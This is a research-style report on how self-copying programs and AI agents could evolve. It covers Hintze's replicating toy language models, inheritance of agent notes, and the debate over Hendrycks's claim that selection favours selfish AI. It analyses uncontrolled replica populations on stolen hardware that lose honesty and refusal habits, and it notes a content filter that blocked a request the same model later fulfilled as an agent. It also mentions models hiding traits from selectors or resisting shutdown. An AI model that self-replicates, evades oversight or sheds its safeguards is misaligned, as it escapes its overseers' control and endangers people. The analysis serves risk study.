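Wilke also argues, citing a proof by Wagner and Krall, that the threshold depends on the unrealistic assumption that no mutation is lethal. A 2007 paper, *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, reached the opposite conclusion. The dispute matters less for programs than it may seem to, because their length is limited even if every error is fatal. In that case, a program that makes w copies leaves we^(−uL) working ones, and its line dies out unless that number is above 1. Its length must therefore be below ln w / u, a limit of the same form as Eigen's.

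### Mutational meltdown

The error threshold would exist even in an infinite population. Small populations that reproduce without sex face another danger. In any generation, the few individuals with no harmful mutations may by chance leave no unmutated offspring. Mutations that exactly reverse earlier ones are rare, so the best type is then gone for good. The next-best type can disappear in the same way. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* credits this argument to Hermann Muller, and biologists call the process Muller's ratchet.

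Population size strongly affects whether any unmutated individuals remain. If each copy acquires U harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces the number of offspring by a fraction s, the share of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at about e^(−U/s). With U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, that is 0.7%. A population of 1,000 would contain about seven unmutated individuals, and a population of 100 would usually contain none.

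As harmful mutations accumulate through the ratchet, individuals leave fewer offspring and the population may shrink. Chance then matters more, so harmful mutations build up faster and the population shrinks again. This feedback is called mutational meltdown. Small populations also produce fewer helpful mutations. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (March 2026) finds that this shortage contributes more to the decline than the buildup of harmful mutations does.

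### File copies and retrained copies

The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits contain about 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits. If every wrong bit were harmful, a replicator with an advantage of σ = 2 would need an error rate below 1.6 per trillion bits, though most single wrong bits would make little difference. Software can easily achieve a lower error rate by checking the copy. The agent calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file, for both the original and the copy, and copies the file again if the checksums differ. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file would pass about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

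For a verified copy, the copying error rate u is therefore effectively zero. This means ln σ / u sets no practical limit on length, and Muller's ratchet cannot operate because there are no mutations to accumulate. Verification does not protect notes or instructions that each replica rewrites.

Retraining is different because the child has to learn everything again from what its parent writes. Suppose a model must reproduce a 2,000-character program to start the next generation, it gets one character in a thousand wrong, and every error is fatal. Only 13.5% of its offspring will work, so it needs more than seven on average for its lineage to survive. At one error in ten thousand, 82% will work and two offspring are more than enough. But each offspring requires a full training run, so a model that reproduces this way would probably have few offspring and live in a small population, where meltdown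 is most likely.

Knowledge is harder to preserve than a short program. If each child kept only a third of its parent's margin over chance, as in Hintze's teaching experiment, selection could make up for the loss only if the parents that reproduced averaged three times the population's mean margin.

### Why selection lowers mutation rates

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a line that copies itself more accurately leaves more working offspring. Suppose each program in two lines makes three copies per generation, and 60% of the copies work in one line and 90% in the other. Each working program then leaves an average of 1.8 working offspring in the first line and 2.7 in the second. After ten generations, the more accurate line has grown about 58 times as much.

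A line that copies itself less accurately is more likely to produce a useful mutation, but it may die out before one appears. Selection can therefore lower the mutation rate even where a higher rate would help the population in the long run. Eigen noticed this conflict in 1971 and wrote that, for further evolution, accuracy should be just high enough for the sequence to survive, because errors supply the variants that can lead to progress.

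Two things keep organisms from copying their DNA perfectly. Checking and repairing DNA takes time and energy that an organism could otherwise use to reproduce. Each further improvement in accuracy also brings a smaller benefit. Halving the rate of harmful mutations from 0.1 per copy to 0.05 gives about 5% more intact offspring, but halving it from 0.0001 to 0.00005 gives only 0.005% more. In a population of N, chance outweighs an advantage smaller than about 1/N, so selection in a population of 10,000 could produce the first improvement but not the second.

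Neither obstacle applies to a program that copies its own file. Verifying a 54-gigabyte copy takes about a minute at a gigabyte per second, while retraining takes days. The program can also go from some errors to none in one step, rather than through many tiny improvements. Hintze argues that a replicator able to copy itself perfectly would do so and then stop evolving. This is a good argument about random errors, but it is weaker for an agent that changes its copies on purpose. If those changes help more often than they harm, a lineage that makes them could outgrow one that does not.

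### Tierra and Avida

Researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve since the early 1990s. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with its own simple machine language, and wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself into free memory. The system introduced random mutations, and when memory filled up, it removed programs, mostly the oldest. Ray gave the programs no task, but they competed for memory and processor time.

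Shorter programs soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions and had lost the code for copying. They ran a neighbour's copying code, so they could multiply only while complete programs were nearby. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that symbiosis evolved as well as parasitism. Ray did not design these relationships, but he made them possible by letting programs run code in each other's memory.

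Avida, a system from 1994, also starts from a hand-written ancestor. A program allocates new memory, copies itself there and splits off the copy. Avida's designers added a reward of extra running time for programs that carry out certain calculations. In a 2003 experiment, Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami rewarded nine logical functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, checking whether two numbers match in each binary digit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations, building on simpler functions that had evolved earlier. When the researchers rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

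Selection can therefore build a complex ability out of random changes, but in this case it needed useful intermediate steps, and the experimenters had chosen which steps to reward. Outside a laboratory, a replicator would gain from a partial skill only if that skill helped it make or keep copies.

### Replicators from random programs

The first replicator need not be written by a person. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, but nothing in the system rewarded copying.

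In 40% of runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-replicators took over the soup of programs within 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often when the researchers turned off random mutations. In another thousand runs of only 128 rounds, they took over just three times, so the replicators were rarely there from the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

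Researchers had detected replicators only after the replicators took over the soup of programs, by measuring how far the soup could be compressed. Some of the same researchers later built a test for individual programs, which runs each one repeatedly against random partners and checks whether its bytes survive. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used this test in *BFF* to compare interaction with random search.

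| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. With that mixture, random search needed about 53 times fewer programs than interaction. (Knierim and colleagues put the factor at roughly 25, apparently because they counted interactions, each of which changes two programs.)

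These results undercut the claim that interaction is an especially good way to find replicators, but random search was faster only when the researchers supplied a helpful mixture of bytes. When all bytes were equally likely, interaction was about six times faster. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copy.

The programming language matters even more. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant of the language. Neither SUBLEQ nor the variant produced a replicator in billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. A given sequence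 of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. An agent with gigabytes of weights will not arise this way, so the first one that copies itself would have to come from existing software.

### When selection is weak

Even when replicas vary and pass on their differences, selection may change little in the time available. A variant that makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest takes 48 generations to reach half, or about 16 months if each generation takes ten days. The longest line of descent in the Toronto worm experiment was seven generations. In that many generations, such a variant would grow from 1% to 1.9% of the population.

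Smaller differences in the number of offspring make the process much slower. With a 1% advantage, the same rise takes about 460 generations, or almost 13 years at ten days per generation. By then companies would have published many better models, and replicators built on those would probably have displaced the whole population.

Selection is also slow when nearly all replicas are alike. For two variants, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of one of them. The variance is 0.25 when the variants are equally common but about 0.01 when one makes up 1% of the population, so the same fitness difference has about a twenty-fifth of the effect.

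A variant with an advantage can still die out by chance. In a population that has stopped growing, the average replica leaves one offspring, so a variant with a 10% advantage has an R of 1.1. By the extinction formula given earlier, the line of a single such replica has a 91% chance of dying out. Even if the line survives this early stage, chance still outweighs any advantage below roughly 1/N, which is 5% in a population of 20. Mass removals add to the role of chance. If a cloud provider closes one account and deletes most of a population at once, the survivors may be whichever replicas were running elsewhere.

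## Experiments in which language models inherit and vary

Selection cannot act on exact copies of a weight file because they do not differ, so replicas could evolve only through something else that their offspring inherit. Hintze built several such systems with very small models. Anthropic tried written notes as another form of inheritance, using a model large enough to work as an agent.

### What offspring can inherit

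The table compares five kinds of inheritance. The costs are for a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

| What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | There is none | Copying 54 GB, about 7 minutes over a gigabit link |
| Altered weights | Random or deliberate changes to the weights | The same file copy |
| A program that trains the offspring | Mistakes in writing out the program | A complete training run |
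| Training data, with a published base model | Changes to the data | A fine-tuning run, about 11 GPU-hours for 100 million tokens |
| Written notes, with the exact weights | Whatever the parent adds or rewrites | The file copy, plus a fraction of a second for the notes |

A complete training run is practical only for tiny models. Even with the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the teaching experiment, Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 fairly good copies would take about four and a half years on one gaming graphics card.

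Nobody seems to have tested inherited training data in an evolving population. Hintze suggests copying a model's weights and fine-tuning each copy on a collection of text that offspring inherit and change, but did not try it. Hintze also knows of no system that inherits, mutates and selects such a collection. *MetaRSI / RSI2* comes close because each successor trains on a growing dataset, but it improves a single system rather than a population of competing ones.

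### A program that trains its child

The model in Hintze's first experiment has learned only one program. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", it writes out this 1,791-character program. The program builds a new network with random weights and trains it on the program's own text, so that this offspring can write out the same program. As in von Neumann's scheme, the text serves both as instructions the computer runs to build the offspring and as data copied to the offspring.

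A sandbox runs each program and prompts each trained model. Models in the sandbox have no network access and cannot read their parents' files, so they cannot reproduce by copying the weights. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the first program.

A language model samples each character from probabilities that it calculates, and the occasional wrong character is a mutation. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, which implies roughly one wrong character in 5,400. Every error was fatal. One offspring, for example, misspelled the name of the file where it was supposed to save its trained model, so the sandbox could not find the model.

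To check that offspring can inherit a mutation, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One error there changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 children of that mutant carried the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. But selection still could not favor one surviving variant over another, because each mutation had either killed the offspring or made no difference.

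### Selection in a population of 100

Hintze therefore designed a replicator that copied itself less accurately but tolerated errors better. Its settings, such as the network's width and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), came from 48 lines of simple arithmetic inside comments. An error in one of these lines shifted a setting slightly without breaking the program. The initial settings were so poor that only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

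A hundred of these models reproduced side by side. Each had a budget of 40 TFLOP (40 trillion FLOP), and used part of it to train itself and 1 TFLOP for each offspring. The next generation was a random draw of 100 from all the offspring, including those that did not work. Nobody scored the models, so a variant could become more common only by having more offspring or by copying itself more accurately.

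Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for the rise.

| Model | Cost of its own training | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 TFLOP | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 TFLOP | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 TFLOP | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the network slightly wider. Training then took more compute, which left enough for only 21 offspring instead of 24, but far more of them were exact copies. The second raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.5. Each mutation was the loss of a single line break, which joined two lines of arithmetic so that neither had any effect. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

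This is natural selection acting on language models, though in a single run. It was fast because the ancestor made so few exact copies that the first mutation multiplied their number by six. A variant with a 10% advantage, as in the earlier example, needs 48 generations to go from 1% of a population to half. The population nearly died out before the good variants spread, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3.

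An earlier population did die out, in an experiment where Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little compute their training used. In generation 17, a mutant with ruined settings, which barely trained its model, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. Natural selection would not have favoured this mutant, since a model without working offspring has no descendants. The selection rule was at fault because it rewarded low compute use whether or not the resulting model worked. An agent that picks its successors by a badly chosen score could make the same mistake.

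### Single lines of descent

Hintze followed single lines of descent over hundreds of steps. At each step, software compared a few offspring and kept the best one as the next parent, which is more like breeding than natural selection. Three lines each carried different additional content.

The first carried a short story that the models copied but never used. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little compute, and the compute needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026. The model lost its attention layer, the part that relates each character to earlier ones, because reciting one fixed text doesn't require it. The story lost its title and some of its words, and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze treats the story as content that selection ignored, but a shorter text takes less compute to copy, so selection may have helped to shorten it.

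The second lineage carried 100 questions with answers, and its model at first answered all of them correctly. Correct answers brought no advantage. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of the 100 question-answer pairs, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. At that rate, half the pairs would have changed after about 700 steps. A replicator that copied its weights exactly would not lose unused knowledge in this way.

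In the third line, selection depended on a task. The program contained a string of 64 letters that controlled a simulated catcher, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The catcher had a blind spot between its sensors, so it needed to remember earlier sensor readings to tell the blocks apart. At the start, it handled 47.5% of the trials correctly. The best possible controller without memory scores 77.5%, and the line passed that within eight steps. It reached 100% at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one GPU.

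It succeeded because most of the variation was in the controller. The training program deliberately scrambled some of the controller's letters and left the copying code alone, so a typical offspring had about four changed letters and could still reproduce. The language model did not guide the search toward better controllers. The score improved about as fast when Hintze had an ordinary program make random changes to the controller instead.

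Even here, parts of the copying process deteriorated. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted because resource use was not penalized. At step 97, the scrambling code itself mutated and could no longer produce three of the twelve possible letters.

### Changing the weights at random

Hintze also tested a method that takes less compute than training every child from scratch. The model again wrote out a program, but this program copied the parent's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching task, and models with better controllers were more likely to become parents. Each model had 10,761 weights.

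The experiment tested four mutation rates, with 100 populations of 100 models at each rate, and ran for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child had about one changed weight on average. Most populations at that rate died out through mutational meltdown. At every rate, the working models' average success rate rose from 50% of trials to only 57–60%. The copying code made up 70% of the program, so most changes that affected the program damaged the model's ability to reproduce.

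Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. All twelve independently evolved the same solution, in which nearly every working model wrote a comment sign in the middle of the line of code that changes the weights. The computer ignores anything after that sign, so the models went on copying their weights but now made exact copies.

This kind of freezing spreads because it prevents harmful mutations in the next generation. Suppose that random changes break 20% of a mutating model's children. A frozen model that is equally good at the task then leaves 25% more working children, and its descendants grow from 1% of the population to half in about 21 generations. To keep up, a mutating line would need to gain more than one correct trial per generation, because each additional correct trial in this experiment made a model 20% more likely to be chosen as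 a parent. The populations gained only about six to eight correct trials in all.

Freezing is less of an advantage when mutations are rare. At the lowest mutation rate, about 3% of children had any changed weights, so a frozen model could have at most about 3% more working children than the others. By the extinction formula, a line that starts with a single model with an advantage that small has about a 97% chance of dying out. Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by not letting exact copies reproduce, but all 80 populations in that test died out.

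These results are evidence against the claim that models will evolve simply because they copy themselves. If the copying process changes weights at random, the line may die out or switch the changes off before it produces many useful ones. But the results count less against evolution when an agent fine-tunes a copy, tests it and discards it if it is worse. Such an agent produces fewer harmful changes and can leave the copying software alone, as the successful block-catching line mostly did.

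### Which models could write a replicating program

Hintze also asked 34 language models to write a replicating program that trains its child. The prompt described what the sandbox does with a program. A model could make up to five attempts per conversation and received an error report after each failure. A program counted as a success if its offspring could also reproduce.

Five of the nine leading models in the test succeeded, as did two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Five other open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters failed, as did all 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4-bit precision. A content filter blocked the direct request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model, working as a coding agent, had written the original programs.

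Hintze concludes that no model small enough for a person's own computer can write such a program yet. That seems too strong. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded, and it fits on a gaming graphics card when quantised to 4 bits, though quantisation might remove this ability. Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same number of parameters, failed, but most of the models were given only one conversation, so a failure is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

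The ability is also limited, because these programs reproduce a tiny network that encodes only the program, not the much larger model that wrote it. Two of the seven programs also included a step that makes sampling errors rarer, which helps a program copy itself reliably but leaves less variation for selection to act on.

### Notes from earlier generations

An agent that copies its weights exactly can still pass on what it has learned as text. Zhou and Freeman tested this with Qwen3.5-9B in their experiments on installing a model on unfamiliar devices. According to 华尔街见闻, they used a harness called Memento. When one agent failed or got stuck, the harness started another and gave it the earlier agent's error logs, debugging notes and record of what it had tried. The first generation succeeded in 45% of attempts. In a test of six generations, the later ones reportedly succeeded in 61% to 84%,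 although nobody had retrained the model.

If each replica makes two attempts in its lifetime and installation is the only step that can fail, that improvement would raise R from 0.9 to between 1.2 and 1.7, so a population that would have died out could grow.

People often call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. It can work much faster than random mutation because the agent can find out what works before it passes anything on. The block-catching line needed more than 2,000 scored offspring to find the right 64 letters. An agent installing software can read an error message, try a likely fix and write down the one that worked. All its offspring then start with that knowledge, whereas a useful mutation starts in one individual and has to spread. In the Price equation,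 this improvement appears in the transmission term.

A model can use notes without further training because it reads them as part of its input. Notes are also quick to send: a 20-megabit home connection can upload 50 kilobytes, the figure in *Personality Self-Replicators* for an agent's text files, in a fiftieth of a second. But reading them takes memory. At four characters per token, 50 kilobytes is about 12,500 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B would need 1.6 gigabytes to hold the intermediate results for them, which is a lot on a TV box with 4 gigabytes.

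It is unclear how much the notes help. 华尔街见闻 presents the figures as success rates for each generation, but gives neither the number of trials nor a comparison with agents that tried again without notes. If the later figures instead include every device on which any agent had succeeded so far, repetition alone could explain them, since independent attempts with a 45% success rate would reach 70% after two tries and 83% after three. The notes should help less on a device that has little in common with the earlier ones.

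A replica passes its notes to its own offspring, but not to the rest of the population unless the replicas have some way to share them. The article's claim that the whole population evolves each time it infects a device is therefore too strong.

Other experiments suggest that agents are often poor judges of what to write down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will come next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026) reports that an agent that wrote 413 notes did worse than one that wrote nine. Anthropic got better results by having the model review its logs between sessions, correct mistakes and write new notes, a process called dreaming.

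The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes a similar problem in Continual-ARC, a test in which puzzles return later in a new form. The notes that agents kept unprompted were mostly general advice and saved almost no effort. Agents solved 52% of the returning puzzles when they had notes naming the puzzle and 81% when they did not. The notes may not have caused the difference, because agents may write more about puzzles they find hard. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that memory could have saved. A tested installation script would probably be more useful to a replicator than general advice.

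Notes also provide the heritable variation that exactly copied weights lack. If two replicas write different notes and one replica's notes make copying more reliable, selection can spread those notes. Errors can spread too, since a child may trust a mistaken note from its parent. As long as new notes help more often than they harm, a lineage gains nothing by leaving its notes unchanged. But once the notes cover the usual problems, most additions might be useless or wrong, and selection could favour agents that stop adding notes, as it favoured the frozen populations.

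### From toy models to capable agents

The models that evolved in Hintze's experiments had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Qwen3.6-27B has more than 20,000 times as many as the largest. Some of the findings should hold at any size. Offspring that cannot reproduce add nothing to later generations, and a line with fewer harmful mutations will outgrow an otherwise equal line.

The rates are much less likely to carry over to large models. A toy model that recites a program of about 2,000 characters can fail if it gets one character wrong. Large models tolerate more damage, since rounding all their weights to 4 bits usually causes only a modest loss in performance. Random changes to a large model might therefore kill fewer offspring, and meltdown might take longer. A capable agent can also keep its copying software in a separate file, where changes to the weights would not alter it, though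 a badly damaged model might be unable to use it.

The toy models also couldn't examine an offspring and decide what to change, so the experiments are good evidence about random errors but little evidence about an agent that modifies its copies on purpose. Hintze thinks the remaining route for large models is to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy, and calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution.

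Hintze's more immediate warning is that small models are already cheap enough to evolve, and that someone could select one for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The low cost justifies caution, but exploiting a weakness would probably be harder to evolve than catching blocks. The block-catching score covered 80 separate trials, so selection could reward slight improvements. A break-in often earns no credit for partial progress, and in Avida the hardest function never evolved when the researchers rewarded only the finished result. A replicator outside the sandbox would also have to find its own computing power, which the sandbox supplied to every model in these experiments.

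## Which traits selection would favour

Very small language models have adapted when their offspring inherited differences that affected copying. If the same happened among capable replicas, some traits would spread and others would disappear. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicts that selection will make the most influential AI systems selfish. He was writing about AI development as a whole, most of which people still control, so his argument needs some adjustment to apply to a population of replicas.

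### Hendrycks's argument

The argument's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require any intention, and a system that helps only systems like itself still counts as selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They will inherit traits because developers build new models from old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. They will spread at different rates because people will adopt some more than others. This all seems right, but it doesn't establish much about whether AI systems would seize power, since Hendrycks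 says that car designs and musical genres meet the same conditions.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so he expects it to do better and give its owners an advantage. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an agent that only seems useful may spread as successfully as one that is.

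But extra options help an agent only if using them brings a net gain. Suppose an agent's owner gains 1 unit when the agent breaks a rule unnoticed and loses 20 when it is caught. Breaking the rule then brings a net gain on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Whether selection favours the less scrupulous agent therefore depends on how well someone monitors it.

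Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He counts an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless as often selfish, even if the system has no concept of a person. Almost any successful automation is selfish by that definition, so it is no surprise that selection favours it. The prediction that selection favours deception or resistance to shutdown is much more interesting and needs separate evidence.

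### Exact copies and designed changes

In *The Selfish Machine*, a detailed reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of variation. The same classification fits an agent that copies its weight file and verifies the copy.

Hendrycks had partly anticipated this objection. He argues that an agent might make its offspring slightly different rather than clone itself, because a competitor that found a weakness in one clone could defeat them all. This gives an agent with foresight a good reason to vary its offspring, but it doesn't show that selection would produce the variation. In Hintze's experiments, twelve populations stopped mutating even though this ended any chance of improvement. The objection therefore holds for exactly copied weights, though replicas could still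 differ in their notes and instructions.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI systems change in large, planned steps and that developers borrow ideas from one another's models. Lines of descent therefore mix, and selection has less to act on. Hendrycks replies that fast change is still evolution, as long as each version resembles the one before it.

So far, design has been much faster than selection. Better training raised the Opus models' success rate in the Palisade tests from 6% to 81% in nine months, while a heritable variant with a 10% advantage would need about 16 months to grow from 1% of a population to half. Hendrycks expects selection to speed up greatly, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. At 30 minutes per copy, the fastest time that Air and colleagues report, a chain that ran for 80 years without a break would have 1.4 million generations.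 If each generation also needed 11 hours of fine-tuning, the chain would have about 60,000, still far more than the seven that the Toronto worm reached.

### Copies that cooperate

Copies of one model might help each other, which seems to count against the prediction that they will be selfish. Biologists explain help between relatives with Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when

r × b > c,

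where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how much more likely the two are to share heritable traits than two random members of the population. (Hendrycks states the condition the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Between a person and an AI system, r is about zero. Between two copies of one model in a population of many different models, r is close to 1, so selection would favour almost any help that does more good than harm.

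Hendrycks accepts this and considers it bad for people, since the copies would favour each other over us. Cooperation between copies therefore doesn't count against his main claim, but it weakens his further suggestion that AI systems could end up in perpetual conflict with one another, at least where one model dominates.

But the rule doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate. If every replica in a population is identical, selection has no differences to act on, so it can't strengthen either cooperation or selfishness. The copies will then cooperate only as far as their training and instructions lead them to. For example, three Claude instances that Anthropic gave competing objectives cooperated little.

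### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich's main criticism is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise needs only Lewontin's conditions, which any breeding also meets, but his second needs blind selection, in which nobody chooses the outcome. Dog breeders, for example, have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to copy. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select for lethality.

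Hendrycks replies that competition leaves the people in charge with less choice than they seem to have, because a company that picks a safer but weaker model may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

In the airline example, choice by people works because passengers are on the plane, so they care whether it crashes, and they can read about accidents. Someone who chooses an AI model may not bear the harm it does to others and may not be able to foresee it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because its uses are so varied and its workings so opaque, but they deny that either difference would by itself favour selfishness.

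A model that understood how people were selecting it could also hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes a selfish model to explain how selfish models arise. Their objection is fair against a purely evolutionary argument, but training could produce the first such model by accident, and people who could not detect its deception would then fail to remove it.

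Both sides agree that AI systems could become dangerous if people lost control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare this to a domestic animal going feral. They say that AI systems would be dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives if they copied themselves without supervision, competed for resources and varied. An open-weight replicator would be in this position.

| Selector | What counts as success | What it rewards | What it ignores |
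|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing models to download and fine-tune | Number of users and derived models | Being useful, seeming useful, running cheaply, doing as asked | Whether the model can copy itself |
| Companies training successors | Becoming the basis of the next model | Test scores, sales, passing safety checks | Anything the tests miss |
| An uncontrolled population | Number of working copies | Anything that helps to make or keep copies | Whether the model is useful or honest |

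Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, treats a model's rate of adoption as its fitness, which suits selection by users, the first selector. People can make a million copies of a model they like even if the model cannot install a copy itself. Selection by users can still favour some traits that worry Hendrycks, who mentions systems that flatter their users or imitate a dead relative so well that people object to deleting them. It can also work against refusals, because users annoyed by a model's refusals can switch to a version without them.

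Companies test their models more thoroughly than most users do and can choose not to build the next model from a bad one, but they can only reject models for flaws their tests detect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. A company that measures intelligence carefully but barely measures interpretability will tend to keep those successors.

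### What an uncontrolled population would reward

In an uncontrolled population, a model can spread without anyone liking it or approving of it. The table lists the traits that seem most likely to matter in such a population. "Toy models" in the table refers to Hintze's.

| Trait | Why it would spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable installation | More attempts produce a working copy | Experimental in toy models, where exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% of offspring |
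| Low cost per copy | The same computing power makes more copies | Experimental in toy models, where the cost fell more than 20,000-fold |
| Small size | More machines can hold a copy | Experimental for simple programs in Tierra, inferred for language models |
| Persistence | Each copy has longer to make others | Inferred |
| Willingness to copy | Fewer opportunities go to waste | Inferred from Palisade's refusal counts |
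| Loss of unused abilities | Nothing removes the copies that lose them | Experimental in toy models, where 26 of 100 stored facts changed in 300 steps |

The traits can conflict. A small model fits on more machines but may be worse at installing itself. Suppose that one reachable machine in a thousand could host Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 33% of its attempts in the Palisade tests, and that one in a hundred could host a 9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would leave more copies if it succeeded in more than 3.3% of its attempts. But if its success rate were zero, as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's was in the same tests, it would leave no copies however many machines could host it.

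Exact copying also cannot turn a large model into a small one. If selection favoured smaller size, replicators founded on smaller models would at first displace those founded on larger ones. An agent could shrink its offspring by rounding their weights further, but this would make them somewhat less capable.

Using fewer resources is an advantage only if the copies work, as Hintze's experiments showed with the mutant that used few resources but was sterile. Efficiency may also matter less for a replicator on stolen hardware, because someone else pays for the electricity, although a copy that needs less computing power would still be quicker to make and harder to notice.

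Persistence can conflict with fast copying, and which of them selection favours depends on how full the available machines are. For example, a fast variant might last 10 days and leave 2 copies, while a long-lived one lasts 60 days and leaves 4. By the doubling-time formula given earlier, the fast variant doubles in about 7 days and the long-lived one in about 14, so the fast one outgrows the other while free machines are plentiful. The long-lived variant can keep growing until it occupies 75% of the suitable machines. Three in four of the fast variant's attempts then land on a machine that already has a replica, so its reproduction number falls to 0.5 and it dies out. Selection would therefore favour fast copying in a new population and persistence in an established one. This follows from a very simple model that nobody has tested with replicas.

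The loss of unused abilities could be the most worrying item in the table, because a replicator doesn't need much of what makes a model safe, such as being honest with users or declining harmful requests. Exact copies would keep these habits. But in a line of models that repeatedly fine-tuned itself to copy better, nothing would preserve them, and they might fade even if they did the replicator no harm. This is an inference from Hintze's toy models, in which the changes were random errors. Fine-tuning a large model might cause different losses, or smaller ones.

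### A worked example: refusing to copy

Refusals show how strong selection on willingness could be. In the Palisade tests on the standard target, Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs and made 9 working replicas in the other 47. Suppose that a heritable variant never refused and otherwise did equally well. It would attempt all 124 runs and make about 24 replicas, which is

124 ÷ 47 ≈ 2.6

times as many. After five generations, one founder of the variant would have about 128 times as many descendants as one founder of the original, because 2.638⁵ ≈ 128.

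The difference could also determine whether a population survives. If each replica had ten opportunities in its lifetime, R would be 0.73 for the original and 1.9 for the variant. Starting from a hundred replicas of each, the original would number about 20 in the fifth generation and the variant about 2,600. Even if only one replica in a thousand were the variant at the start, the variant would make up 47% of the population after seven generations.

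The most important assumption behind these figures is that the variant exists. All 124 runs used the same weights, and whether a run refused depended on the wording of the prompt and on chance, neither of which a copy would inherit. Exact copies of Qwen3.5-122B would all have the same tendency to refuse, so selection could not reduce it. The variation would have to come from fine-tuning or from changes to the inherited instructions.

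The example also assumes a constant refusal rate. In the Palisade tests, the rate was zero at the second hop and 78% at the third, so the variant would have had no advantage at the second hop and a 4.5-fold advantage at the third.

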